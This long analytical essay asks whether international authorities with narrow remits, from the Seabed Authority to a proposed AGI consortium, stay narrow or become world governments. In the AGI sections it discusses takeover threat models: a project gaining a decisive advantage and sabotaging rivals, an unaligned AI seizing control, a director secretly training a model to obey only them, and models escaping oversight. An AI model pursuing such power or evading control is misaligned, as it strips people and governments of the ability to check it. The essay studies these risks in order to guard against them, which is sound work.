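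Intelsat's members sold off the business in 2001, but kept a small intergovernmental organisation to make sure the new company continued to serve poor and remote countries. Intelsat's remit shrank because other ways of sending a signal appeared and its leading member no longer wanted to protect it.

### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority governs mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which covers a little over half of the world's ocean floor. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the minerals there the "common heritage of mankind" and allows mining them only through the Authority.

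The original design included an operating arm, the Enterprise, which would have mined on behalf of all countries. A company that wanted a site would have had to identify two of equal value, and the Authority would have reserved one for the Enterprise or a developing country. Member states would have provided loans and guarantees for the Enterprise's first mine, and companies would have had to sell the Enterprise their technology.

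Most rich countries refused to join on these terms. A 1994 agreement removed the duties to finance the Enterprise and sell it technology. It also required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures, and left its work to the Authority's secretariat until it did. The agreement kept the reserved sites, but the Enterprise has never mined anything. Most rich countries joined after the agreement, but the United States did not, even though it had been guaranteed a seat on the Authority's governing council.

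The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not agreed on rules for commercial mining. More than 40 governments support a moratorium. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the council put off the rules again at its July 2026 meeting. The German news report *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) confirms that the annual session ended without agreement.

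Since 2025 the United States has challenged the Authority's exclusive claim. President Trump ordered officials that year to speed up seabed mining, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied for American permission to mine in international waters under a 1980 US law. In September 2026 conservation groups sued the US agency responsible, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, for certifying the application without showing the public the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

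Other companies have followed it. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a mineral-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, companies have applied for or received American rights to an area about half as large as the one already set aside internationally, according to an analysis in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Some of the American claims overlap with the Authority's contracts and reserved sites. No other country is known to accept such applications, and nobody has begun commercial mining anywhere. The United States also auctioned two leases on 19 November 2026, but these cover US waters off American Samoa, where the Authority has no power (Seas At Risk, *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases*, 2026).

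Two of the Authority's own contractors, the Metals Company subsidiaries NORI and TOML, have sued it in the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), no court had previously examined the legal limits of the Authority's discretion. The Chamber's judges can check whether the Authority exceeds its powers, but they have no comparable power over a large state that never joined.

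### Do narrow bodies usually widen?

Five well-known cases could easily mislead, but Hooghe and colleagues provide a broader test with their 76 organisations. They classed an organisation as general-purpose if its founding documents set open-ended aims, like the European Union's "ever closer union", and as task-specific if the documents spelled out a particular problem. They then used eight legal, financial and organisational indicators to record which of 25 policies each organisation dealt with in each year from 1950 to 2010.

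| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 32 | 44 |
| Median number of members, start and end of the period | 7, then 10 | 34, then 97 |
| Average policies added between founding and 2010 | 6.2 | About 1 |
| Average policies added per year | 0.185 | 0.022 |

At these rates, a general-purpose organisation takes on a new policy about every five years, and a task-specific organisation does so about every 45 years. Task-specific organisations have mostly grown by admitting more countries.

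Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019) finds that open-ended aims still predict growth after controlling for the members' wealth, their number, how democratic they are and how unequal in power. Such aims are associated with between one and one and a half extra policies per decade. A shared religion, culture, region, political system and legal tradition also predict growth. A worldwide authority over atomic energy or AI would have a limited aim and members with very little of this in common, so both findings suggest it would stay narrow.

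This is the strongest evidence that remits do not grow automatically. It does not prove that careful drafting prevents growth, because founders who want an organisation to grow tend to write open-ended aims and those who don't will write precise ones, so the wording may only reflect what they already intended. Hooghe and colleagues also expect one exception to their rule: a task-specific body will take on new policies if its problem spreads into other areas. The problems raised by a technology that changes medicine, finance and war might well spread in this way.

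The method also counts policies without measuring how deeply an organisation intrudes in each. The new powers nuclear inspectors gained after Iraq would not count as growth, because atomic energy is still one field. By the same measure, an AI authority that went from counting chips to licensing research might appear not to have grown.

Hooghe and Marks (2014) also found that general-purpose organisations tend to delegate more to independent officials, while task-specific ones more often pool authority, meaning that states take binding decisions together and can outvote one another. A country that joins a task-specific body may therefore have more to fear from being outvoted by the other members than from the staff.

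Liu (2026) argues in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* that official mandates are a poor guide to daily work. Liu collected 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024 to see what they hired people to do, and found that staff often worked outside their organisation's formal field. UNESCO's official responsibility for education has not changed, for example, but the share of its work devoted to education has fallen.

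Liu found that organisations moved into climate change and AI only when their most powerful member state made those subjects a priority. After Donald Trump won the US election in 2016, US-dominated organisations did less on climate. In interviews, senior officials said they took up new subjects to stay relevant and keep their funding. A former leader of the International Monetary Fund said that its mandate had stayed the same while the definition of "macro-critical", or crucial to the whole economy, kept changing. The Australian Treasury, in a paper Liu quotes, wrote that "the challenge is knowing when to stop".

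The two studies are compatible because Hooghe and colleagues measure what states have formally authorised, while Liu measures how staff spend their time. An organisation can hire a climate economist without gaining the right to command anyone. But an authority with binding powers and a vaguely defined task could reinterpret that task in the same way to extend its control to new activities. If Liu is right about the direction of expansion, its powers would grow towards whatever its strongest member wanted, so a legal limit would protect the weaker members least.

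### Weak bodies and strong members

None of these bodies controlled a technology it could have used to overpower its members. The High Authority could fine a steel company, but it could do little if a government told the company to carry on. Euratom's plutonium is kept in its members' own stores. North Korea ordered the nuclear inspectors to leave, and they left. The United States can issue its own seabed permits. Members could ignore each body, withhold money from it or leave it, and several did. The bodies stayed within their limits largely because their members were stronger, so we cannot tell from their record whether written limits would restrain an authority stronger than its members.

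The nuclear comparison is fairer for an inspectorate such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement than for a consortium that built AGI. But nuclear inspectors had time to recover from missing a secret programme. Iraq had not finished a bomb when they found its programme, and governments then took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. An AI inspectorate that missed a secret training run might discover its mistake only after the model was finished and its developers had copied the weights.

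## Is control of one decisive technology already world government?

An authority that any government can expel, as North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors, will not stop a great power from building a forbidden weapon. But if the authority were strong enough to stay, a critic could say that its narrow remit disguised a world government, which the member states had created without admitting it.

### The disguise argument

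The charge rests on four premises:

1. To control a dangerous technology, the authority must be able to overrule the strongest state in that field.
2. This takes superior force, or something equally effective, such as control of a supply the state cannot do without.
3. Whoever has that much power can prevail in any other field too.
4. Nobody else can then hold the authority to its legal limits, so they bind it only while it chooses to obey them.

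If all four are true, any authority that works is a world government that has so far chosen to govern only one thing.

Suppose a treaty bans large AI training runs and the United States starts one in Texas. The authority must be able to shut down the data centre even if the American army defends it. An authority with that much force could also make the United States change its tax laws, even though the treaty doesn't authorise it to do so.

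Thomas Hobbes supplied most of this reasoning in *Leviathan* (1651). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the classic account of sovereignty as coercive legal authority. He thought a sovereign's powers depended on one another. A ruler who gave up command of the army would keep the courts in vain, because nobody would enforce their judgments. Hobbes also denied that a sovereign could be subject to the law, because anyone with the power to judge and punish the sovereign would be the real sovereign.

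Hobbes did not conclude that the world needed a single ruler. He thought states protect their subjects' livelihoods even when they are hostile to each other, so a world of separate states is much less miserable than life without any state. Nuclear weapons weaken that argument, since a war between states could now kill most of the people they are supposed to protect.

In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He defined it by its means because states have at some time taken on almost every task, so no list of tasks could distinguish them from other bodies. If he was right, limiting an authority to one task does not make it any less of a state.

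Craig applies Weber's test to nuclear weapons in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*. He argues that only a world state could reliably end the danger of nuclear war. Such a state might be fairly weak in other respects, but it would have to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and stop anyone from building more. Without that monopoly it could not make a nuclear power obey, and it would eventually have to fight one or collapse. Craig quotes the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who told a US Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government".

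Craig shares the fear of global tyranny, but he thinks it is better to admit that a world state is necessary and work out how to restrain it. In 1946, Oppenheimer hoped that states could give up just enough sovereignty to control atomic energy and keep the rest. If the four premises are true, a state that gives up that much cannot be sure of keeping any of the rest.

### Who decides how far the powers reach?

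Lawyers use the German term *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* for the power to decide how far powers extend, including one's own. It covers both changing the list of powers and ruling on whether a particular act falls within it.

The member states of the European Union decide which powers it has. In *Defending Sovereign Statehood Against Transforming the Union into a State*, Grimm (2009), a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, explains the court's view that the member states transferred a number of powers to the European Community but kept their sovereignty, and that they decide which further powers to transfer.

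European and German judges disagree about who has the final say on particular European acts. The European Court of Justice holds that only it can annul European laws. In October 1993 Germany's constitutional court said it would itself examine whether European acts stayed within the powers that states had transferred. According to Boom (1995), this caused "quite a stir".

Some treaty clauses let governments extend European powers without a new treaty, for example by replacing unanimous decisions with majority votes. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also held that the German parliament remains responsible for such changes. Parliament need not pass a law if the treaty describes the matters concerned specifically enough, but it must still exercise its responsibility in another way. Even with this supervision, according to *Lisbon Judgment of the German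 Federal Constitutional Court*, the European Union's freedom of action has grown so much that the Union resembles a federal state in some fields.

The judges' disagreement became an open conflict in May 2020. The European Central Bank had bought more than two trillion euros of public-sector bonds, and the European Court of Justice had ruled that it could. The German court held that both had exceeded their powers. Unless the European Central Bank justified the purchases within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part. The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission began legal action against Germany in 2021 and dropped it after the German government promised to respect the primacy of European law.

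Neither court has given up its claim. Europe can tolerate this because the member governments have the police and soldiers, and they want the Union to continue. A global authority over a decisive technology could not leave the question open so easily. As with the doubtful cases in the 1946 plan, either a powerful state or the authority itself might end up setting the limits. States could set up an independent court, but someone would have to enforce its judgment against the loser, and on Hobbes's reasoning the enforcer would be the real sovereign.

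### Federations with listed powers

The US federal government could defeat any American state in battle, yet courts have sometimes held it to the law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered officials to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do this. He returned the mills at once, although he commanded the armed forces and the Court had no troops to enforce its ruling.

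Anyone who relies on this example denies the fourth premise, that a supreme power obeys its limits only while it chooses to. Truman would have taken a great risk by refusing to obey, because officials might have resigned and Congress might have impeached him. This is a reply to the critic who says he simply chose to obey. Weber's definition allows for such resistance because it refers to *legitimate* force, and people may stop carrying out orders they no longer regard as legitimate. If the premise were true of every body with superior force, no constitution would limit any government. Hobbes accepted something close to that, but the evidence is against him.

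American courts have been less strict about the constitution's list of federal powers, which allows Congress to regulate commerce between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown 239 bushels of wheat above his quota, largely for use on his own farm. The judges reasoned that many farmers doing the same would together affect the national market. From 1937 until 1995, the Court did not find that any federal law regulating private conduct exceeded the commerce power. In 1995 it struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools for exceeding that power. Congress then passed the ban again, limited to guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce, which includes nearly all guns.

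The legal limits on a federation can therefore constrain it and still change a great deal. A global authority would have only one listed power, but if that power covered AI, its judges could probably interpret it as broadly as American judges interpreted the power to regulate commerce. And if machines carried out the authority's orders, as they might for a minimal singleton, officials could not restrain it by refusing to cooperate.

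### Dividing sovereignty among levels

The philosopher Thomas Pogge rejects the assumption that final authority must lie in one place. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992), he recommends a "vertical dispersal" of sovereignty, which would spread both government and patriotic feeling over nested territorial units, such as towns, provinces, states and the world. In *Europa y una federación global* (1997), he traces Kant's hesitation over world government to an "unsound belief in the indivisibility of sovereignty". Because of that belief, Kant saw only two possibilities, a federation too weak to secure peace and a world government that was unrealistic and dangerous. Pogge thinks the European Union falls between the two.

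Under such an arrangement, a world body might have the final say on plutonium, a state on criminal law and a town on its parks. This contradicts the third premise, that whoever prevails in one field can prevail in all of them.

Pogge is right that legal authority can be divided, as states have often done. Force is harder to divide. The European Union cannot overpower its members because they kept their armies. If a world body alone controlled a technology that could defeat every army, states and towns would still have their legal powers but could use them only with its permission. Dispersing sovereignty would protect them only if force were dispersed too.

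### Deudney's restraint without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has tried to design an order in which no one has superior force. He accepts that ordinary relations between states are too dangerous in a nuclear age, but denies that the remedy must be a body able to overpower the strongest state. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney 2024) describes the "minimal world federalists" of the early nuclear age, who wanted a world state limited to a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Like other supporters of a world state, they worried about despotism. The movement proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on.

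Deudney uses the word "negarchy" for order that comes from mutual restraint. He contrasts it with anarchy, which has no authoritative order, and hierarchy, in which order comes from subordination (Inoguchi 2008, reviewing *Bounding Power*). His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so it was not a state in Weber's sense, but its members were not independent enough to form an ordinary system of states.

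In 1788, James Madison estimated that the federal government could support an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, while the state governments could oppose it with nearly half a million militiamen. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a tax on whiskey in 1794, President Washington had to use militia from four states to stop them.

Deudney proposes a nuclear version, which would have these main features:

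- States would dismantle all deployed nuclear weapons and greatly reduce their stocks of bomb material, which he says would now roughly fill a school gymnasium.
- They would keep the means to rebuild weapons at isolated and heavily defended sites, which would be alike in every member state and open to monitoring by the others.
- More than one authority would have to approve any decision to use nuclear weapons.
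- States would write matching restraints into their own constitutions, and courts could try individual leaders for breaking them.
- The union would have almost no force of its own, and members could withdraw.

If one state began to rebuild its bombs, the others would notice and could rebuild theirs. The consultants of 1946 had a similar idea when they planned to spread the Atomic Development Authority's plants among countries. Deudney would also have leaders swear oaths to the union's constitution. He even suggests that they might sometimes watch a nuclear explosion together, from the minimum safe distance, to remind them what the weapons do.

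Deudney does not always avoid the term "world government". The publisher of his book *Bounding Power* describes its aim as "mutually restraining world government". But the union he proposed in 2024 could not force its strongest member to do anything, so the argument that such a body is world government in disguise does not apply to it.

Craig doubts that such a union could remain without a ruler. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and one secret arsenal would threaten everyone else, so he thinks the union would have to acquire the powers of a state to make sure nobody cheated. In 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be good enough. Craig also argues that only the United States could set up the liberal order Deudney has in mind, and that Russia and China would refuse to join an American-led system.

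The second objection relies partly on an essay in which Deudney and John Ikenberry called for American power to promote democracy worldwide. It has less force against the 2024 proposal, because countries without nuclear weapons could start parts of it among themselves. Cheating remains a problem. To be certain that nobody was hiding a bomb, the members would need inspections much more intrusive than a weak union could impose. Deudney relies instead on the members' ability to rebuild, but a state with twenty hidden bombs might attack the rebuilding sites before the others were ready. His plan to fortify those sites would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

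The American precedent is also mixed. By 1861 the states disagreed about whether the federal government could keep slavery out of the western territories and whether a state could leave the union. No institution had a final say that both sides accepted, and the war that settled these questions killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Inoguchi asks how the world could reach Deudney's order without the violence and hierarchy it is supposed to prevent.

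The plan would be harder to adapt to AI. Deudney wants to "lengthen the fuse", so that a government that decided to use a weapon would need considerable time to make one. A state that had promised to delete a dangerous model could keep a copy of the weights and run it within hours.

### Can a decisive weapon settle everything?

Deudney reports that James Burnham wanted the United States to use its early monopoly on atomic bombs to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then form a world government. The United States did not try this, and during the four years its monopoly lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin for eleven months.

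The monopoly was therefore far from enough for the United States to prevail in every field. The country had few bombs at first. Destroying a city is also a poor way to enforce a trade agreement or protect an election abroad, and few governments would believe a threat to do so over a minor dispute. A larger arsenal would have made the United States more dangerous, but it would not have made nuclear threats suitable or believable in such disputes.

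This is good evidence against the third premise for technologies that can only destroy. But AGI could also run factories, gather intelligence, persuade voters and design weapons. Its owner could make small threats as well as large ones, and could offer rewards. A body with much better AI than everyone else could extend its power to almost any field, because the AI itself would be useful there.

### From AGI project to world government

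In January 2026 Forethought described how the first AGI project could gain this power without a treaty granting it. If researchers solved alignment, meaning they could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them, the project would have to choose a constitution for its AI. This document would describe how the AI should behave. The obvious choice would be to give the project's governing board the final say whenever the constitution was unclear or needed changing. The board would then have something like *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* over the AI and any later systems that the AI built.

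An intelligence explosion then follows, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. This might give the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It could also stop rivals from developing superintelligence, through persuasion, sabotage or force. Forethought calls these examples speculative. The project could still give power back, for instance by publishing the model's weights, but that would be its own decision.

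The conclusion depends on several conditions:

- Alignment works. If it does not, the AI might take control from the project as well as from everyone else.
- The board really controls the systems.
- AI improves very fast.
- The improvement continues long enough to produce very large advantages.
- It is concentrated, meaning that the project needs little help from outsiders.
- Nobody else stops the project in time.

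Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but does not know how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be. It says only that nobody can rule out one that is extreme in all three respects.

Whether a project would become a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. If one government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips unless they received the model weights. A consortium of countries would be harder to threaten, because its members would have more military power between them, could control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

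A group of governments that joined together to prevent one country from dominating would therefore weaken the outside checks on the project. In exchange, members could check one another from inside. Forethought illustrates the benefit with a simple model. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a democratic leader would try to make the project autocratic, and that *n* leaders would have to cooperate to succeed. The risk is then:

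0.2ⁿ

With four leaders the risk is 0.16 per cent. But the model treats the leaders' intentions as independent, and one crisis could push them all the same way. The risk also depends on *n*, the number of leaders who would really be needed. In Forethought's Intelsat plan, encryption might require six founding governments to agree before anyone could use the weights. If the United States could defeat the encryption, *n* would fall to one and the risk would return to 20 per cent.

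Forethought recommends designing the project as a possible world government from the beginning, rather than trying to solve the problem by keeping its remit narrow. The initial rules would be temporary, and members would renegotiate them later. Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes, which would hardly be necessary for an organisation that only ran data centres. The shares would be fixed because, if every person had one vote, AGI might allow a country to take over the system by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

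### Bottlenecks and close competitors

Forethought briefly describes an opposite outcome, in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up, practical effects arrive gradually, and governments cope. In that case the first AGI project would be rich and important but could not rule anyone.

A simple calculation shows how much bottlenecks could matter. Suppose AI does a fraction *p* of the work of AI research *s* times as fast as people do, while everything else, such as waiting for experiments or new chips, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is:

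1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, research goes only about 9.2 times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes up most of the time. A six-month lead would then equal about 4.6 years of progress at the old pace. If AI can speed up only half the work, research goes about twice as fast and the same lead equals about a year. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true fraction. They suggest that bottlenecks could prevent an extreme lead, but that a moderate bottleneck would still leave a large one.

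The project would also have to turn better research into power over other countries before they caught up. Software can spread in hours, but factories, robots and weapons take longer to build, and an adversary with nuclear-armed submarines could still retaliate. Competitors could steal the leading model's weights or learn from its output. Training is also getting cheaper, which would help them catch up and makes a compute threshold hard to maintain.

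These are strong reasons to doubt that the first project to build AGI would automatically rule the world. They apply less to a consortium with a legal monopoly, because its members would have banned competitors. If the consortium also controlled the chip supply, outsiders would lose one of the bottlenecks they could use against it. The more effective the monopoly, the more its members would have to rely on technical bottlenecks and their own control of the project to limit its power.

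### Three questions for three authorities

The Atomic Development Authority would have failed Weber's test because it was to have only token guards. Craig points out that in 1946 only the United States could have staffed the inspections and supplied the forces to invade a violator. The Authority might therefore have defeated other members with American help, but could not have defeated the United States.

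The argument that control of one decisive technology is world government in disguise applies most clearly to the minimal singleton, which is supreme by definition. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent.

An AGI consortium could start as weak as the Atomic Development Authority and become as strong as a singleton without any amendment to its treaty. The answers in the last column can therefore change over time.

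| | Atomic Development Authority | Minimal singleton | AGI consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what falls within its remit? | The charter in clear cases. The consultants did not settle who would decide the doubtful ones | Bostrom does not say. The singleton could overrule anyone else's decision | In Forethought's plan, member states can amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote. The board may have the final say over the AI itself |
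| Who can stop it when it exceeds its remit? | Any large state that hosts its plants, by seizing them | Nobody outside it. Internal checks might work if it had them | At first, member governments, chip suppliers and rival states. After an extreme intelligence explosion, perhaps only members who still controlled the weights or data centres |
| Could it defeat its strongest member? | No | Yes, by definition | Not at first. Possibly, if AI progress were fast, sustained and concentrated enough |

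## Does a narrow remit reduce the danger of tyranny?

A global authority might watch people so closely that nobody dared to oppose it. A faction or member state might capture it, or its own staff might seize the technology they were supposed to guard. Any of these abuses would be much worse if it became permanent. A narrow remit gives some protection, but how much depends heavily on the technology.

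### Surveillance

A narrow remit keeps surveillance narrow only if few people can do what the authority forbids. The Atomic Development Authority would have watched mines, reactors and laboratories, which most people never enter. MIRI's inspectors could begin with data centres, but they would have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters of chips as training became cheaper. A minimal singleton guarding against a weapon that anyone could make at home would have to watch everybody, even if its remit covered only one kind of crime. This surveillance would cost roughly 1 per cent of world output.

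A narrow remit restricts what officials may do with a recording, but not what the recording contains. A camera that films people's hands to check that they aren't making a virus also captures whom they meet and what they say about the government. Software that deleted everything harmless before an official saw it would be safer than a legal promise, but whoever controlled the software could change it.

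The forum post *Singleton* suggests, as a personal impression, that Britain's many CCTV cameras have so far brought neither the repression that critics feared nor the fall in crime that supporters promised. Cameras evidently do not create a tyranny by themselves, but Britain also has elections, independent courts and freer neighbours to copy if it went wrong. The same post counts a stable world tyranny backed by mass surveillance as an existential risk.

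### Capture by a faction or a state

People will try harder to capture an authority that would give them more power. Whoever captured the Atomic Development Authority would have acquired power stations and a say in where to build new ones, but the host countries' armies could have taken the plants back. An AGI consortium would own something useful in nearly every field, so limiting it to AI would hardly make it less tempting to capture.

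A single task makes an institution easier to judge. The Cato Institute argues that world government would worsen the voter ignorance that already troubles national democracies. That ignorance might be less of a problem with a body that did only one thing. Rost describes how this works for central banks, where legislators can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so if a bank explains itself badly, its leaders may still have to answer to a committee and may lose their jobs.

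Rost expects the checks to fail together if the authority is a machine far more intelligent than its overseers. The overseers could not follow its explanations, tell whether it had caused a good result, or be sure that it would accept a penalty. A faction that controlled such a machine could use the same difficulties to avoid being held to account.

### Seizure by the staff

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report paid little attention to the employees of its proposed Atomic Development Authority. Engineers at one of the Authority's reactors might have stolen plutonium, but they would still have had to build bombs, and a few bombs would not have let them govern a country.

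A powerful enough AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a usurper would otherwise need. If the director of an AGI consortium secretly trained its model to obey only the director, fewer people could block a coup by refusing to take part. The consortium's legal remit would not stop a director who was already breaking the law. Its monopoly might even help the director, because no other laboratory would have a comparable model to detect or resist the coup.

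*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal audits, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and response plans for "internal power grabs". Auditors might discover a secret loyalty in time, but they could not overpower the director, so someone outside the project would need the power to shut it down.

### Would a tyranny last?

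In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why totalitarian governments have been short-lived. He notes that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war, that Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan worries that this may have been luck, and that a future regime could learn to last longer.

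Caplan thinks that whether a totalitarian state lasts depends mainly on succession. It survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, the state has to keep up with them, so its future leaders must learn about the outside world, and what they learn demoralises them. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

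A machine singleton would have two advantages over an authority run by people in a world of independent states. It would never have to die or hand power to an unreliable successor, and no freer country would be strong enough to discredit it.

*Singleton* is more hopeful, although it rules out the possibility of a popular revolution under total surveillance. Based on an informal reading of history, it suggests that dictatorships are not very stable and that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent transition. But it asks whether the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have collapsed if their citizens had not been able to leave in such numbers. Historians can study isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan, but they have no good example of a large, modern democracy with nothing outside it.

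Bostrom lists the ways in which other countries correct a bad state. The table shows which of these a narrow remit preserves, assuming that the states under the authority remain independent in everything else.

| What corrects a bad state | In matters left to states | In the authority's own field |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors overtake it | Still works | Fails, because nobody may compete |
| Other states intervene | Still works | Works only if they are stronger than the authority |
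| People emigrate | Still works | Fails, because the rules apply everywhere |
| Technology arrives from abroad | Mostly works | Fails for whatever the authority bans |
| A foreign success inspires reform | Still works | Fails, because no country may try the alternative |

A narrow remit limits how much of life one bad institution can damage, but it does not make that institution easier to correct in its own field. If a member state closed its newspapers, journalists could flee and publish abroad. The authority, however, has to enforce its bans in every country, because allowing forbidden research in even one would defeat its purpose. If it wrongly banned a safe kind of medical AI, patients could not travel to a country that allowed it, and no country could show that the ban was a mistake.

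Even the entries in the middle column depend on states keeping enough power to act independently. An AGI consortium that gained a decisive lead over everyone else could also shut down the newspapers.

### Is an idle power a tyrant?

If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, a minimal singleton that did nothing except prevent engineered plagues would take away only your freedom to make one.

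On the rival view of freedom as non-domination, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit gives the example of a benevolent despot who protects people very well from one another, but only while his goodwill lasts. The singleton's subjects would depend on its restraint in the same way.

*Digital Domination* (2025) explains how a power can affect people without being exercised. A slave who expects his master to interfere will try to please him, so the master controls the slave's behaviour without interfering. A government under a singleton might similarly abandon a space programme because it guessed the singleton would object. The singleton's influence would then extend beyond its remit even though it had never exceeded its instructions.

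Pettit offers three practical tests of freedom. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The representatives of free peoples can talk straight to each other, without pleading or giving orders. The third test is whether people who lose from a law can regard it as tough luck, or have reason to see a hostile or partial will behind it. A machine singleton that nobody controlled would fail the second test, because every government that dealt with it would have to plead.

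Pettit accepts some limits on states, and he allows that a world state might satisfy his ideal better than the present system, though he thinks one is very unlikely. His ideal depends on whether people control the state, so a democratic singleton could satisfy it if its citizens could, in practice, change its laws and remove its leaders. Rost adds that a right to override a machine is of little use to people who lack the practical ability to exercise it.

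In Pettit's view, states should not be free to harm other peoples or to exploit shared resources, such as fish stocks, unilaterally. He also distinguishes limits that a state accepts by treaty from those that outsiders impose. A ban on atomic bombs could prevent harm to other peoples and be accepted by treaty. The Atomic Development Authority meets these standards fairly well, since states would have joined by ratifying its charter and the strongest of them could have ended it, though small states would have had less control. An AGI consortium might begin with the same kind of consent, but it would still dominate any member that later could neither leave nor resist.

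Critics say that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Any national army could overthrow its government, and any large group could join together against one person, so by that standard everybody would always be unfree. The best reply is that domination comes in degrees. Pettit requires only that interference be difficult and risky enough that people have no reason to fear it. Generals who plan a coup must persuade thousands of soldiers and may go to prison if they fail. A singleton would face no such obstacles unless its makers had built them in.

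People who define freedom as non-interference also have reason to fear an idle power, because it may not stay idle. If a singleton had a 1 per cent chance each year of abandoning its restraint, the chance that it would do so within a century would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The two views lead to different conclusions only if the power is certain never to interfere. Pettit would still object to it then, while someone who cares only about interference would not. Nobody can be certain of that with a real institution, so in practice both sides should want other people to be able to stop it.

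### Spreading the facilities

Both the 1946 plan and Forethought's would spread facilities among countries, which prevents one government from taking everything in a single raid.

The protection is weaker for AI. If the United States seized the half of the data centres that Forethought's proposal would put on its territory, it could still train the next model in about twice the time, and it could run a finished model on far fewer chips. Encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, as Forethought suggests, would help, but running the model requires decrypting them somewhere. If that happened in an American data centre, only the security of the hardware would stop the United States from copying them.

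Spreading the facilities across more sites makes the whole project harder to seize but makes theft from part of it easier, because there are more guards, engineers and networks for a thief to exploit. Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make information harder to protect.

### Several governments in control

Shared control is meant to stop one country's leader from turning the authority into a personal dictatorship. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies should be safer than a single democracy for two reasons. First, each government will insist on checks because it fears the others. Second, few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the coalition's median leader is much less likely to want to be one than a leader chosen at random.

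Suppose that nine leaders have equal votes and that each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting autocracy. The median leader wants it only if at least five of them do, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. In Forethought's plan, however, the United States would have a majority of the votes by itself. The American president would therefore control ordinary decisions, and the risk for those would be 20 per cent. The median leader would matter only for decisions that need wider agreement.

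Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a government of all countries. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought also argues that the United States would never accept global democracy and might build AGI alone if others demanded it.

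The survey gives some reason to choose members carefully, but it doesn't show that democracies would treat outsiders well. By Pettit's standard, most people would live under a power they did not control, even if that power gave them money and promised to respect their borders.

Shared control is also slow. Nine governments might spend months arguing over whether to stop a model that could escape in days. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to an incompetent decision that allows AI to take over.

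### Time limits and renegotiation

Ancient Rome had a limited authority of this kind. In an emergency, the Senate could have a dictator appointed with very broad powers, but for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. The people around him expected him to leave and could have punished him for staying. But in 44 BC Julius Caesar, who had the army's support, became dictator for life.

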